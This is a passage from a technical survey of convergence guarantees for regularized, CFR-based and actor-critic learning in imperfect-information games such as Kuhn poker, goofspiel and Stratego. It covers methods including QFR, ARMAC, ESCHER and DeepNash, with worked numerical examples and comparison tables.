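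*NashDreamer* (2026) sums up the difference by noting that R-NaD provably reaches a Nash equilibrium, while MMD has guarantees only for a quantal response equilibrium. That is fair for a fixed magnet, but it leaves out R-NaD's condition on the equilibria, and there is now a comparable theorem for a moving magnet. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, analysed iterative MMD, which runs MMD until it settles and then moves the magnet to the solution. Let $z_k$ be the solution of round $k$, $z^*$ any Nash equilibrium, and $D$ a Bregman divergence, a family of distance measures that includes half the squared distance and the KL divergence. Then

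$$D(z^*,z_{k+1})\le D(z^*,z_k)-D(z_{k+1},z_k).$$

Each round therefore brings the players closer to equilibrium by at least as much as they moved. If they don't move, they have reached an equilibrium. Perolat and colleagues' proof depends on a similar inequality.

Yu and colleagues proved that the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, provided one lies in the interior of the region where the penalty is defined. With an entropy penalty, this again means an equilibrium that uses every action. With a squared-distance penalty, the condition always holds, so the theorem covers Kuhn poker. The theorem gives no convergence rate and assumes that every round runs to completion. The method also stores one probability for each complete plan, which specifies an action for every information state. A player has 64 plans in Kuhn poker, while at least one player in Leduc has more than $10^{140}$. The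 argument would probably also work in sequence form, which needs only one entry per action.

### Three kinds of action value

All of these theorems rely on exact values. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) designed QFR to learn from sampled hands. They first decided which value to estimate. Suppose an action is worth 5 once play reaches a certain information state. Chance and the opponent lead there with probability 0.01, and the player's own earlier moves do so with probability 0.5.

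| Value | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary action value | $Q$ | 5 |
| Counterfactual value | $0.01\times5$ | 0.05 |
| Trajectory Q-value | $0.5\times0.01\times5$ | 0.025 |

The trajectory Q-value is the easiest to estimate without bias. If a hand passes through the state and the player takes the action, the learner records the payoff divided by the action's probability there. Otherwise it records zero. These records average to the trajectory Q-value. To estimate the counterfactual value, the learner must also divide by the probability of its own earlier moves. After 20 choices at even odds, that probability is about one in a million, so a single hand could produce an estimate about a million times larger than its payoff.

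The trajectory Q-value is also the entry $\eta_i(s)v^c(s,a)$ of the ordinary policy gradient when the policy is a table of probabilities. Changes in the weight $\eta_i(s)$ invalidated the 2018 proof. QFR keeps the weight and limits how much it can vary.

### How QFR controls the weights

QFR gives every action a minimum probability, so the player's own moves reach each of its information states with probability at least $\gamma>0$, which keeps the weight from vanishing. This minimum also changes the game slightly. For example, a player who must bet at least 1% of the time with every card cannot follow the equilibrium rule of never betting first with a queen.

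The next ingredient is a penalty that a sampled hand can estimate. Earlier methods, including MMD, use a dilated regularizer, which weights the penalty at each information state by the player's own reach probability. The bidilated regularizer of Liu and colleagues includes chance and the opponent as well:

$$\psi_i=\sum_s\eta_i(s)\,B(s)\,\psi_s\big(\pi_i(\cdot|s)\big),$$

where $\psi_s$ is a local penalty such as negative entropy. The weight is now the probability that a hand visits $s$, so the learner can simply add up the local penalties at the states it visits. In the example above, a hand visits the state with probability 0.005 while the dilated weight is 0.5. An unbiased estimate of the dilated regularizer would therefore have to multiply the penalty by 100 on every visit. Perolat and colleagues' payments between players produce the same weighting as the bidilated regularizer. The drawback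 is a weak pull at states to which the opponent seldom leads, which is one reason why both players have to explore.

The last ingredient is a separate step size $\alpha(s)$ for every information state. Let $m_t(s)=1/\eta_i(s)$ be the factor that would turn the trajectory Q-value in round $t$ back into a counterfactual value. In the proof, the distance between the policy at $s$ and its target appears with the coefficient

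$$\frac{m_t(s)-m_{t-1}(s)}{\alpha(s)}-\tau B_{t-1}(s).$$

The first part measures the harm done by the changing weight, and the second measures the stabilizing effect of the penalty. Convergence requires the second to outweigh the first. The weight changes only as fast as the policies at earlier decisions, so the first part is at most a constant times the ratio of the earlier step sizes to $\alpha(s)$. The proof makes this ratio small by using larger step sizes deeper in the game, so that policies at later decisions can adjust to the slower changes at earlier ones.

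The theorem's constants can make the required ratios between step sizes extreme. Suppose values are at most 1, the penalty is entropy with $\tau=0.1$, and $\gamma=0.01$. The version of the theorem for exact values then requires each decision's step size to be about six million times that of the decision before it. In Kuhn poker, where a hand can contain three decisions, the last step size would have to be more than ten trillion times the first.

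### What the theorem guarantees

In each round of QFR, the players play one hand with their current policies and update the information states they visited. The update is a form of mirror descent that also uses the latest estimate as a prediction of the next one. After $T$ rounds with step sizes of order $1/\sqrt T$, the following holds with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=2}^{T}D(z^*,z_t)=O\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt T}\right).$$

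Here $z^*$ is the unique equilibrium of the game with the penalty and the forced exploration. At least one policy must be as close to $z^*$ as the policies are on average, which gives best-iterate convergence. A divergence behaves like a squared distance, so the bound on the distance is only of order $T^{-1/4}$, and halving that bound takes 16 times as many hands.

Liu and colleagues suggest computing exploitability regularly to find a good policy. That is impractical in a large game, but the bound on the average divergence still helps in choosing a policy. At most a tenth of the policies can have a divergence more than ten times the average, so a policy picked at random from the run has at least a 90% chance of being within that limit, though the last policy may exceed it.

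The penalty adds exploitability of order $\tau$ in the original game. Liu and colleagues note that weakening the penalty over time, a standard technique, can remove this bias, but their theorem covers only a fixed $\tau$.

With exact values, the same type of guarantee holds whether the update uses counterfactual values, trajectory Q-values or ordinary action values. It holds for ordinary action values even though Srinivasan and colleagues' second theorem failed for them. The weights for ordinary action values depend on the opponent's earlier moves instead of the player's own, and QFR slows both players' early decisions. Exact ordinary action values can therefore lead to an approximate equilibrium if the update includes a penalty, forced exploration and suitable step sizes.

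The theorem assumes a table with a separate policy for every information state. The method has no critic, since it updates from the complete payoff of each hand. A learned critic would reduce the noise in these updates but introduce errors that the proof does not cover.

In tabular experiments, Liu and colleagues ran QFR 100 times in each of four small games. It reached lower exploitability than MMD and sampled versions of CFR in all four, but BalancedFTRL narrowly beat it in Liar's Dice, with 0.167 against 0.174. QFR was tuned more thoroughly than BalancedFTRL. The researchers searched over its learning rate, penalty, exploration and type of regularizer, but only over BalancedFTRL's learning rate. They also used the same learning rate for QFR at every information state, rather than the increasing step sizes the theorem requires. Increasing step sizes may therefore be more necessary for the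 proof than for the algorithm, at least in small games.

### Collecting data with the right weights

Other methods build on CFR and avoid the problem of changing weights through the way they collect data. Their guarantees apply to the average policy.

*The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (Gruslys, Lanctot and colleagues, 2020) introduces ARMAC, an algorithm that stores past policies instead of past data. To train a player, ARMAC repeatedly picks an old version of the opponent at random and plays a game against it. A critic that takes both players' observations as input estimates the advantages against that opponent, and a second network learns the average of these advantages at each information state. Regret matching then turns the averages into the next policy.

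This gives each old opponent the correct weight. In the earlier queen example, calling had an advantage of 1 against a frequent bluffer and −1 against an opponent who bet only with kings, and the two cancelled when weighted equally. The frequent bluffer bets twice as often, so ARMAC's replayed hands contain twice as many of its bets. The average over those hands is $\frac23\times1-\frac13\times1=\frac13$, and the player learns to call.

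Gruslys and colleagues proved that the averages equal CFR's total regrets up to a factor that is the same for every action. This factor cancels out in regret matching, so with exact estimates ARMAC produces the same policies as CFR. The proof assumes a network flexible enough to act as a table, an accurate critic and, in the limit, infinitely many hands per round, none of which a real run has.

*ESCHER* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2022) makes the weight constant. While one player learns, it samples its actions from a fixed policy, such as a uniform one, and the opponent uses its current policy, so the learner's probability of reaching an information state is the same in every round. In the counterexample to the 2018 proof, an action had regrets of +1 and −0.1 with weights of 0.1 and 1, so the weighted sum was zero. With a constant weight of 0.5, the sum is 0.45, and the learner can tell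 that the action was worth taking.

The ESCHER theorem states that, with high probability, the average policy converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. It assumes a table of regrets and the exact value of every history, and it does not count the computation needed to obtain those values, which McAleer and colleagues acknowledge would be large. The regret bound is inversely proportional to the smallest probability of reaching any situation under the fixed sampling policy. If a player makes 20 binary choices uniformly at random, that probability is about one in a million. Liu and colleagues object that fixed sampling also collects much of its data from situations that sensible players would avoid.

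Actor-Critic Hedge (ACH), which Haobo Fu and colleagues published in 2021, uses ordinary action values and samples approximately from the current policies. Liu and colleagues say that even ACH's average policy does not converge to the set of Nash equilibria, and that the analysis of ACH may require infinitely many samples per round.

The table compares these methods with the regularized ones. All the convergence proofs are tabular, if we count ARMAC's idealized network as a table.

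| Method | Values used | Feedback in the proof | What converges, and to what |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-NaD | Counterfactual | Exact, continuous time | Current policy, to a Nash equilibrium if every equilibrium uses every action |
| MMD | Sequence-form gradients | Exact | Last policy, to a quantal response equilibrium |
| Iterative MMD | Gradients over complete plans | Exact | Last policy, to a Nash equilibrium, under a condition on the penalty |
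| QFR | Trajectory Q-values | Sampled hands | Best policy, to an equilibrium with penalty and exploration |
| ARMAC | Advantages from a critic that sees both sides | Exact values, unlimited hands | Average policy, to a Nash equilibrium |
| ESCHER | Exact history values | Sampled hands with fixed exploration | Average policy, to an approximate Nash equilibrium |
| ACH | Ordinary action values | Unlimited hands | No convergence to Nash equilibria, according to Liu and colleagues |

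### The price of the last policy

None of these theorems guarantees that the last policy converges when the players learn from sampled hands. Recent work on matrix games, in which each player makes a single choice, suggests why this is hard. *The Harder Path* (2026) notes that with exact payoffs, the error of the last policy in optimistic mirror descent shrinks exponentially, faster than the error of the average policy, which is of order $1/T$ after $T$ iterations.

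Sampling reverses the order, so the average policy converges faster than the last one. Under bandit feedback, where players learn only the payoffs of the actions they took, standard algorithms achieve an error of order $t^{-1/2}$ for the average policy. Côme Fiegel and colleagues proved that the last policy's error cannot shrink faster than $t^{-1/3}$ in expectation, or $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability, according to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026). If we ignore constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds at the first rate, a million at the second and 100 million at the third.

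*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general method for turning an algorithm whose average policy converges into one whose last policy converges. One simple way this can work is for both players to play the running averages of their policies. An action's payoff against the opponent's average policy is the average of its payoffs against the opponent's individual policies. If $g_t$ lists each action's payoff against the average after $t$ rounds, then $t\,g_t-(t-1)\,g_{t-1}$ recovers the payoffs against the newest policy, which the original algorithm needs. With sampled payoffs, multiplying by $t$ also magnifies the noise. The resulting rate under bandit feedback is $T^{-1/5}$, which improves on earlier rates of $T^{-1/8}$ and $T^{-1/6}$.

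Hait and colleagues show that the last policy need not converge more slowly than the average policy if each player also sees which action the opponent took. The last policy can then reach the $t^{-1/2}$ rate with high probability. Their algorithm estimates the payoffs, solves the estimated game with a log-barrier penalty and changes its policy only rarely. The theorem applies to matrix games. In poker, a player usually sees the opponent's bets but not the cards behind them, so poker falls somewhere between the two kinds of feedback.

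All three works assume policies small enough to write down as a list of probabilities. Any finite game with hidden information can be rewritten as a matrix game with one action for every complete plan, but the theorems are still not useful for large games. The $T^{-1/5}$ bound contains the fifth root of the number of actions, and that root would exceed $10^{28}$ if each complete plan in Leduc were an action.

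For games with several moves, Yu and colleagues propose NashPG, a sampled version of iterative MMD. It uses ordinary policy gradients with a KL penalty and resets the reference policy after a fixed number of updates. They state that it has no convergence guarantee. The entropy-based penalty may exclude every equilibrium of a game like Kuhn poker, the algorithm stops each round before the players' policies have converged, and it penalizes action probabilities instead of probabilities of complete plans.

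The last change may be the easiest to justify. NashPG weights its penalty by how often play visits each information state, as the bidilated regularizer does, but it does not add the opponent's penalty to a player's reward. The analysis of QFR shows that such a weighting can be sound, but only with forced exploration and carefully ordered step sizes, and NashPG requires neither.

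## What has been proved for function approximation in partially observable games?

Several theorems cover function approximation in partially observable games, but none shows that a standard neural actor-critic reaches an equilibrium. Some bound a player's regret in terms of a network's errors but do not show that training makes these errors small. Others bound the amount of data a learner needs but assume it can solve planning problems that are intractable in general. The only method that is plainly an actor-critic is for cooperating agents, and its theorems compare it with another learner rather than the best policy.

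### Regret bounds that take the error as given

Tabular CFR stores a running total of regret for every action in every information state. *Solving Games with Functional Regret Estimation* (Waugh, Morrill and colleagues, 2014) replaces this table with a regression model. Its algorithm, regression CFR, describes each action and information state by a list of features and trains one model to predict the average regret from them. Regret matching then turns the predictions into the next policy. The method computes the regrets it trains on by going through the game tree, so it has no critic.

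D'Orazio, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games*, tightened the original bound. Let $R_k(s)$ be the true regret totals at information state $s$ after $k$ rounds, $\tilde R_k(s)$ the predicted totals and $U$ the largest counterfactual value in absolute terms. After $T$ rounds, the player's average regret is at most

$$\sum_s\sqrt{\frac{4U^2(|A|-1)}{T}+\frac{4U}{T^2}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big\|[R_{k-1}(s)]^+-[\tilde R_{k-1}(s)]^+\big\|_1}.$$

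The first term under the root reflects the usual regret from learning and vanishes with training. The second depends on the model's error in the totals, and it also vanishes if that error never exceeds some fixed number. In that case, the average policies in a two-player zero-sum game approach a Nash equilibrium.

But regret totals can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and so can the errors in predicting them. If the model's error in the average regret stays at $\delta$, its error in the total after $k$ rounds is $k\delta$. The second term then approaches $2U\delta$, so the bound levels off at $\sqrt{2U\delta}$ per information state. In Kuhn poker, $U$ is 2/3 and each player has six information states. If the error in the average regrets is 0.01 chips, the bound allows each player an average regret of 0.69, or an exploitability of 1.39. Uniformly random play has a lower exploitability,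 11/12. To guarantee an average regret below 0.01, $\delta$ would have to be below about two millionths of a chip.

This is a worst case, and averaging can make up for a limited representation. The seven-weight actor for Kuhn poker cannot represent an equilibrium. But player 2's weights could change over the rounds, so that it bluffs with the jack in one third of them, calls with the queen in another third, and does neither in the rest, while always betting with the king. The average of these policies is almost exactly player 2's equilibrium policy. The theorem does not show that learning would find such a sequence.

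### From regret matching to softmax

D'Orazio and colleagues also proved a bound for actors that use a softmax, as most actor-critic methods do. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy that a softmax with temperature $\tau$ would produce from the true totals, and $\tilde\pi_k$ the policy the player actually uses. The average regret is at most

$$\sum_s\left[\frac{\tau\ln|A|}{T}+\frac{2U^2}{\tau}+\frac{2U}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\|\pi_k(\cdot|s)-\tilde\pi_k(\cdot|s)\|_1\right].$$

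With $\tau$ proportional to $\sqrt T$, the first two terms vanish, leaving the average distance between the two policies. If every probability in Kuhn poker is wrong by one percentage point, this last term adds up to 0.16 chips per player.

This bound nearly covers a policy-gradient method. Neural replicator dynamics (NeuRD) trains a network to raise each action's score in proportion to its regret, much as the natural policy gradient does in the tabular case. D'Orazio and colleagues show that NeuRD is a version of their algorithm in which each round's target is the network's own previous score plus the new regret. Because each target includes an earlier prediction, a small error repeated every round can accumulate.

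Their experiments varied the number of features in linear models for Leduc poker and two versions of the card game goofspiel. More features led to lower exploitability. The softmax did better at moderate levels of error in Leduc and in one version of goofspiel, while regret matching did better when the error was small. These experiments isolate the effect of a limited representation because the researchers computed the exact regrets at every information state, kept the average policy in a table and used a form of linear regression that always finds its best fit. A neural network learning from sampled games has none of these advantages.

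*Bounds for Approximate Regret-Matching Algorithms* (2019) extends this type of analysis to other kinds of regret, including those that lead to correlated equilibria in general-sum games.

### Deep CFR and the missing guarantee for training

*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) introduces Deep CFR, which uses neural networks and sampled parts of the game tree. It has no critic either. In each round it stores new regret samples in a large buffer and trains a network on them. According to *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025), Deep CFR trains this network from scratch every time and relies on a perfect simulator for its preferred sampling method.

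Under the theorem, if the buffer is large enough, the average regret is, with high probability, at most a constant proportional to the square root of the approximation error. Halving this bound therefore requires reducing the error to a quarter of its value. The error is the difference between the network's mean squared loss and the lowest loss any function could achieve on the same data.

The theorem does not ensure that this difference is small. The network may be unable to represent the regrets, or gradient descent may stop at poor weights. The training loss alone is not enough to detect these problems, because even the best possible predictor has a positive loss. For example, if an action's regret alternates between 1 and −1, the best prediction is 0, with a loss of 1. A loss of 1.01 is nearly optimal here but could be far from optimal on less variable data.

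Waugh and colleagues point out that adding a separate indicator feature for every action, with suitable regularization, can remove the error in the long run. In a game, this means one feature for every action in every information state, which makes the representation as large as a tabular one.

Deep CFR can introduce a further error when it trains a second network to imitate the average policy. A small network may fail to do this even if it could represent every individual policy, as in the example of the seven-weight actor. *DREAM* (2020) describes Single Deep CFR, which avoids this error by saving the network from every round and picking one at random to play each whole game. This reproduces the average policy exactly but requires more storage.

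### Learning a model from informative observations

Other work bounds the number of games needed to learn, instead of taking the errors as given. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin proved in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) that a learner can find approximate Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria with a polynomial number of samples if the number of agents is small and the game is weakly revealing. The weakly revealing condition, in its simplest form, closely resembles the observability condition for POMDPs.

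Their algorithm extends the single-agent method of *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022). It keeps every model of the game whose likelihood is close to that of the best-fitting model, then plans as if the most favourable of these models were true. If the resulting policies do worse than expected, the new data lower that model's likelihood relative to the others. For example, suppose an observation has probability 0.8 but a model puts it at 0.6. Each independent sample lowers the model's log-likelihood by an average of 0.09 relative to the true model's. If the algorithm keeps only models within 10 of the highest log-likelihood, it discards this one after about 110 samples.

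This method plans with explicit models instead of adjusting a policy with a critic, so it is not an actor-critic method. The planning step is the main obstacle to using it. Cai and colleagues note that such algorithms typically require an oracle for optimistic planning, a hypothetical subroutine that searches over both policies and plausible models. The theorems cover the number of games played but not the computation inside this subroutine.

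### Playing against an opponent who adapts

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies a learner whose opponent reacts to its recent policies. Ordinary regret can be misleading here because it ignores how the opponent would have reacted to a different policy. Suppose two players each earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator 0. The opponent copies the learner's previous policy. A learner that always defects soon faces constant defection. Cooperating against that would earn 0, so the learner's ordinary regret is practically zero. But if the learner had cooperated from the start, the opponent would have done so too, and the learner would have earned 2 per episode instead of 1. Policy regret counts this loss by comparing the learner's earnings with what the best fixed policy would have earned,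 given the responses that policy would have caused.

For an opponent who remembers the last $m$ policies, Arora proves that the policy regret after $T$ episodes of length $H$ is of order

$$H\sqrt{\bar\beta_T\,d_E\,T}+mH\log T,$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $\bar\beta_T$ reflects how many models remain plausible and $d_E$ measures how many different experiments the learner may need to tell them apart. The average regret therefore falls as $1/\sqrt T$, and a lower bound shows that this dependence on $T$ and $d_E$ is the best possible.

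The algorithm plans optimistically, then keeps the same policy for up to $2^e$ episodes in its $e$-th stage. It discards the first $m-1$ episodes of each stage because the opponent is still reacting to earlier policies. A statistical test ends the stage early if the data contradict the chosen model. Without that test, the learner could spend a constant fraction of its episodes on one policy chosen from poor information.

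The theorem allows some function approximation. Arora bounds $d_E$ for tabular models, certain linear models and low-rank transitions, but not for neural networks. These bounds grow exponentially with $\kappa$, the number of consecutive observations needed to reveal the hidden state. For a game with 10 states, where each player has two actions and three observations, the main term of the tabular bound is 3,600 per step at $\kappa=1$ and about 24 million at $\kappa=5$.

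The opponent's response must also change smoothly with the learner's policy. The weakly revealing condition is strict because, as printed, it must hold for every response the learner considers possible. If one possible opponent never takes a certain action, two models that differ only in the effect of that action produce identical observations, and the condition fails. To avoid this, the learner would have to know such effects in advance or face only opponents who keep trying every action.

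Arora acknowledges that optimistic planning is computationally hard, as is planning in a POMDP even when the model is known. The result also concerns how well one learner does against its opponent, not whether the two players approach an equilibrium.

### Training together and acting separately

Many practical methods use centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, the algorithm has access to the hidden state and every agent's observations, but each agent must later act on only its own information. Cai and colleagues prove guarantees for two such algorithms that avoid intractable oracles by restricting the game.

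The first, equilibrium distillation, learns an equilibrium as if every agent could see the state, then teaches each agent to infer the state from its own information. This requires that each agent's information determine the state exactly at every step. The learned decoding must also remain accurate when one agent deviates, because an equilibrium depends on the reward an agent could get by deviating. With two agents, ten steps and a target error of 0.1, the theorem requires each agent to misidentify the state at any step with probability at most 1 in 8,000. The number of episodes and the computing time are both polynomial.

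Poker doesn't meet this requirement because no player can deduce the opponent's card. It would meet a weaker requirement, that the players can identify the state by pooling their information, but Cai and colleagues prove that computing even a coarse correlated equilibrium is PSPACE-hard for games with this property. Access to the state during training doesn't help, because the problem is hard even when the rules are known.

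The second algorithm, like their single-agent asymmetric actor-critic, averages state-based values over a learned belief. But it is a form of optimistic value iteration, which solves for an equilibrium at each step instead of improving an actor gradually. It finds approximate Nash equilibria in two-player zero-sum games and approximate correlated or coarse correlated equilibria in general-sum games.

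If the beliefs are accurate, the number of episodes needed is of order $H^4|S||A||O|/\varepsilon^2$, where $|O|$ is the number of joint observations. For 10 steps, 10 states, 4 joint actions, 9 joint observations and an error of 0.1, this is 360 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Learning the beliefs also takes a polynomial number of episodes, but the total computing time is quasi-polynomial.

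Besides observability, the second algorithm requires agents to share enough information. Information that all agents know is common, and the rest is private. Given the common information, the probabilities of the hidden state and the private information must not depend on the agents' policies. This holds, for instance, if all agents reveal their observations and actions one step later. It fails in Kuhn poker, where what a bet reveals about a player's card depends on how often that player bluffs. The theorem therefore excludes games in which players must infer an opponent's hidden information from strategic behaviour.

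Both multiagent theorems are tabular. Cai and colleagues extend their single-agent distillation method to function approximation, but not these equilibrium results.

### Cooperating agents with separate observations

Hidden information is hard to handle even when agents share a reward. In 2002, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding an optimal joint policy for two cooperating agents with separate observations is NEXP-complete, even given the complete model. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithms, but no one has proved the same for PSPACE.

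The problem is hard partly because each agent must plan for what the other may have seen. With two possible observations per step, an agent has 2,046 observation histories over ten steps. If it chooses between two actions after each history, it has more than $10^{615}$ deterministic policies, and the best one depends on the other agent's policy. A neural network can represent many of these policies compactly, but finding the best pair of policies remains hard in the worst case.

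Convergence to a stationary point is a more modest goal, and in some cases it follows from single-agent theory. Suppose the agents share a reward, have finite memories updated by fixed rules, and train with a critic that takes the state and all the memories as input. The state and memories together have the Markov property, so the team is equivalent to one agent whose actor uses only part of the critic's input. Konda and Tsitsiklis's theorem does not require the actor to use the whole state, so it applies if its other assumptions hold, although the resulting policies may still be poor.

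Zhaikhan, Khammassi and Sayed (2025), in *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments*, analyse an actor-critic method without a central critic. Each agent keeps a belief about the state, updates it with its own observation and combines it with its neighbours' beliefs. Before each update, the agent weakens its belief by raising every probability to the power $1-\sigma$ and rescaling. With $\sigma=0.2$, a belief of 90% in one of two states falls to 85%. This weakening helps the agent detect changes in the state. After combining beliefs, the agent treats the most likely state as the true one and takes one actor-critic step.

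The critic is a linear function whose only features are indicators of the estimated state, so it has one weight per state, as a table does. The actor has one weight for each combination of state and action. The agents must also know how likely each observation is in every state, communicate over a connected network and collect data with fixed policies.

The theorems compare this learner with one that observes the true state, and bound the expected distance between their critic weights and between their actor parameters. They do not bound the distance to an optimal policy. They also require the actor's step sizes to have a finite sum, so even the learner that observes the state may stop before it reaches a stationary point.

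The comparison requires slowly changing states. If $\epsilon$ measures how often the state changes, the probability of misidentifying it is eventually at most of order $\epsilon\log(1/\epsilon)$. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 makes this bound about seven times smaller. Zhaikhan and colleagues conclude that the actor can come arbitrarily close to the one that sees the state, but their bounds do not show this. The sum of the critic's step sizes must grow as $1/(\epsilon\log(1/\epsilon))$, which offsets the reduction in error. The bound on the critic's error therefore stays finite but does not shrink to zero, and this error also enters the actor's bound.

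In simulations, a row of pistons had to push a ball to the left, and each piston detected only a nearby ball. The estimated position usually matched the true one, except just after the ball had moved. Reducing the probability that the ball moved from 0.25 to 0.125 brought the two learners closer together.

### How much can players forget?

A network with limited memory cannot use the complete history of an endless game. Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, bound the loss when players remember only the last $\ell$ pieces of common and private information. They construct a finite Markov game from these shortened histories and prove that any Nash equilibrium of this game is an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original.

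The theorem requires old information to lose its influence on beliefs and on what becomes common knowledge later. In their example, this influence shrinks by a factor $\alpha<1$ with every step. With rewards of at most $\bar r$ in absolute value, the theorem then bounds the gain from deviating by

$$\frac{10\,\bar r\,\alpha^\ell}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For $\bar r=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.5$, a window of 14 steps makes this less than 0.1. If there are four possible pieces of common information per step, the finite game has about 268 million full windows. It has even more actions, because each action specifies a move for every possible private window. With two moves and two possible pieces of private information per step, a player has about $10^{4932}$ actions.

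More informative signals help with observability, but a signal that is too informative can violate the sufficient condition for forgetting. Suppose the hidden state has two values, and the next-state probabilities from these two values differ by at most 0.25. A signal that is correct two thirds of the time gives $\alpha=0.5$, but one that is correct 80% of the time gives $\alpha=1$, so the guarantee no longer applies.

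Sang and Maheshwari also assume that beliefs based on common information do not depend on the players' strategies, which again excludes poker. Their result is about the equilibria of the shortened game and includes no learning algorithm. Finding such an equilibrium remains difficult, especially with general-sum payoffs. An actor-critic trained on windows would also be subject to bootstrapping errors, because the windows from real play need not have the Markov property.

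| Result | Actor-critic? | Function approximation | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waugh and colleagues, D'Orazio and colleagues | No, though the softmax version is related to policy gradients | Any regression model, with its error taken as given | Bound on average regret |
| *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* | No | Neural networks, with their error taken as given | Bound on average regret with high probability |
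| Liu, Szepesvári and Jin | No | Learned model of the game | Approximate equilibrium from polynomial data |
| Arora | No | Tabular, linear or low-rank models | Low policy regret, given optimistic planning |
| Cai and colleagues | Only in outline | Tables in the multiagent theorems | Approximate equilibrium under restrictions on information |
| Zhaikhan and colleagues | Yes | One weight per estimated state | Bounded distance from a learner that sees the state |
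| Sang and Maheshwari | No learning algorithm | Finite windows | Bounded equilibrium error from forgetting |

### The missing theorem for neural actor-critics

No theorem appears to cover an ordinary neural actor-critic learning from sampled play between opponents with hidden information, even in work from 2026. Based on the softmax regret bound, a proof could aim to show that, on average over the rounds, the network's policy approaches the softmax of the true counterfactual regret totals at every information state.

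An ordinary actor-critic is not trained to estimate these totals, because its updates include the changing weights that invalidated the 2018 proofs. A larger network or a better critic would not remove those weights.

Changing the update to add up counterfactual regrets, as NeuRD can, would address this problem. A proof would then have to show that the critic estimates the regrets accurately while both players' policies keep changing the data. It would also have to bound the actor's errors in situations that rarely occur in training, since an opponent could exploit those errors by making the situations more common.

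Regularized methods are another option, but their proofs do not carry over directly to networks. QFR, for example, needs a different step size at each information state so that later decisions can adjust to earlier ones. A network cannot simply follow this schedule, because changing one shared weight can alter the policy at both early and late decisions.

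## What do neural-network experiments show where the proofs stop?

Policy-gradient methods with neural networks have reached fairly low exploitability in games with millions of information states, and they have beaten expert players in far larger ones. None of the convergence theorems covers these runs. How much the results show about convergence depends on how researchers tested the trained policies.

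### Three ways to test a policy

Exact exploitability is the most reliable test. With one player's policy frozen, a program works backwards from the end of the game and finds the other player's most profitable action at every information state. It weights the hidden possibilities by how likely chance and the frozen policy are to produce them. The answer doesn't depend on luck or training, but the program has to cover the whole game. (Many papers report half of the sum used so far. Uniformly random play in Kuhn poker has an exploitability of 11/12 by the earlier definition, while *BluffJAX* (2026), which presents a library of games with hidden information, lists it as 0.4583.)

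In larger games, researchers freeze the trained policy and train a new agent, an exploiter, to beat it. A successful exploiter proves that the policy has a weakness. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) reports that in the video game Street Fighter, PPO exploiters succeeded 90% to 100% of the time against agents trained by self-play, by fictitious self-play or in a league of past opponents.

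An unsuccessful exploiter is much weaker evidence, because it may have trained badly. *NashDreamer* ran ten exploiters from each seat against every trained policy in a 13-card version of goofspiel. Against its best method, the strongest exploiters together gained 0.168 per game, while the average ones gained 0.093. Against two of the ten trained policies, the average exploiter did worse than the policy does against itself. Small samples also add noise. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, scored each exploiter over about 140 games, so if every game counts as 1 or −1, the average score has a standard error of up to about 0.08.

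Matches against people or programs are the least informative test of convergence. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock breaks even on average against a perfect opponent, who chooses at random, but anyone who notices the habit can win every round. Match results can miss the same kind of weakness in trained policies. In 13-card goofspiel, *NashDreamer* found no difference in head-to-head win rate between methods whose estimated exploitability differed by a factor of two or more.

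### DeepNash in Stratego

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and then tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type usually stays hidden until it attacks or is attacked. There are about $10^{66}$ possible arrangements per player and $10^{535}$ nodes in the game tree, too many to store in a table. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepNash, which learned the game entirely by playing against itself.

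DeepNash keeps the main loop of regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD), with its payments between the players and its moving reference policy. A deep network replaces the table, and the actor learns with the NeuRD update. The critic learns from complete games, with a correction for data from slightly older policies. Several of these choices take DeepNash outside the convergence theorem:

| | R-NaD theorem | DeepNash |
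|---|---|---|
| Altered game | Solved exactly | Trained for 10,000 to 100,000 steps per reference |
| Payments | Divided by the probability that chance and the opponent lead to the history | Not divided |
| Values | Exact | Estimated from sampled games |
| Memory | Complete | The last 40 moves and a summary of what is publicly known |
| Final policy | The solution itself | Drops actions with a probability below 3% |

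The last row addresses a side effect of the softmax, which gives every action, even a terrible one, some probability. A player that blunders with probability 0.1% per move will probably get through 50 moves safely, but has a 63% chance of blundering at least once in 1,000 moves. An opponent who understands this can stall until the player blunders. DeepNash therefore learned to round small probabilities to zero late in training, and it applied a similar filter when it played.

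DeepNash also used two hand-written checks during matches. One ruled out possible identities for an unknown piece based on attacks the piece had not made. The other looked two steps ahead to remove obvious mistakes, and it affected less than 1.5% of turns against people. Neither significantly improved DeepNash's results against a copy without them. Perolat and colleagues kept them because they seemed to prevent mistakes that human opponents had exposed, which illustrates that self-play matches can miss such mistakes.

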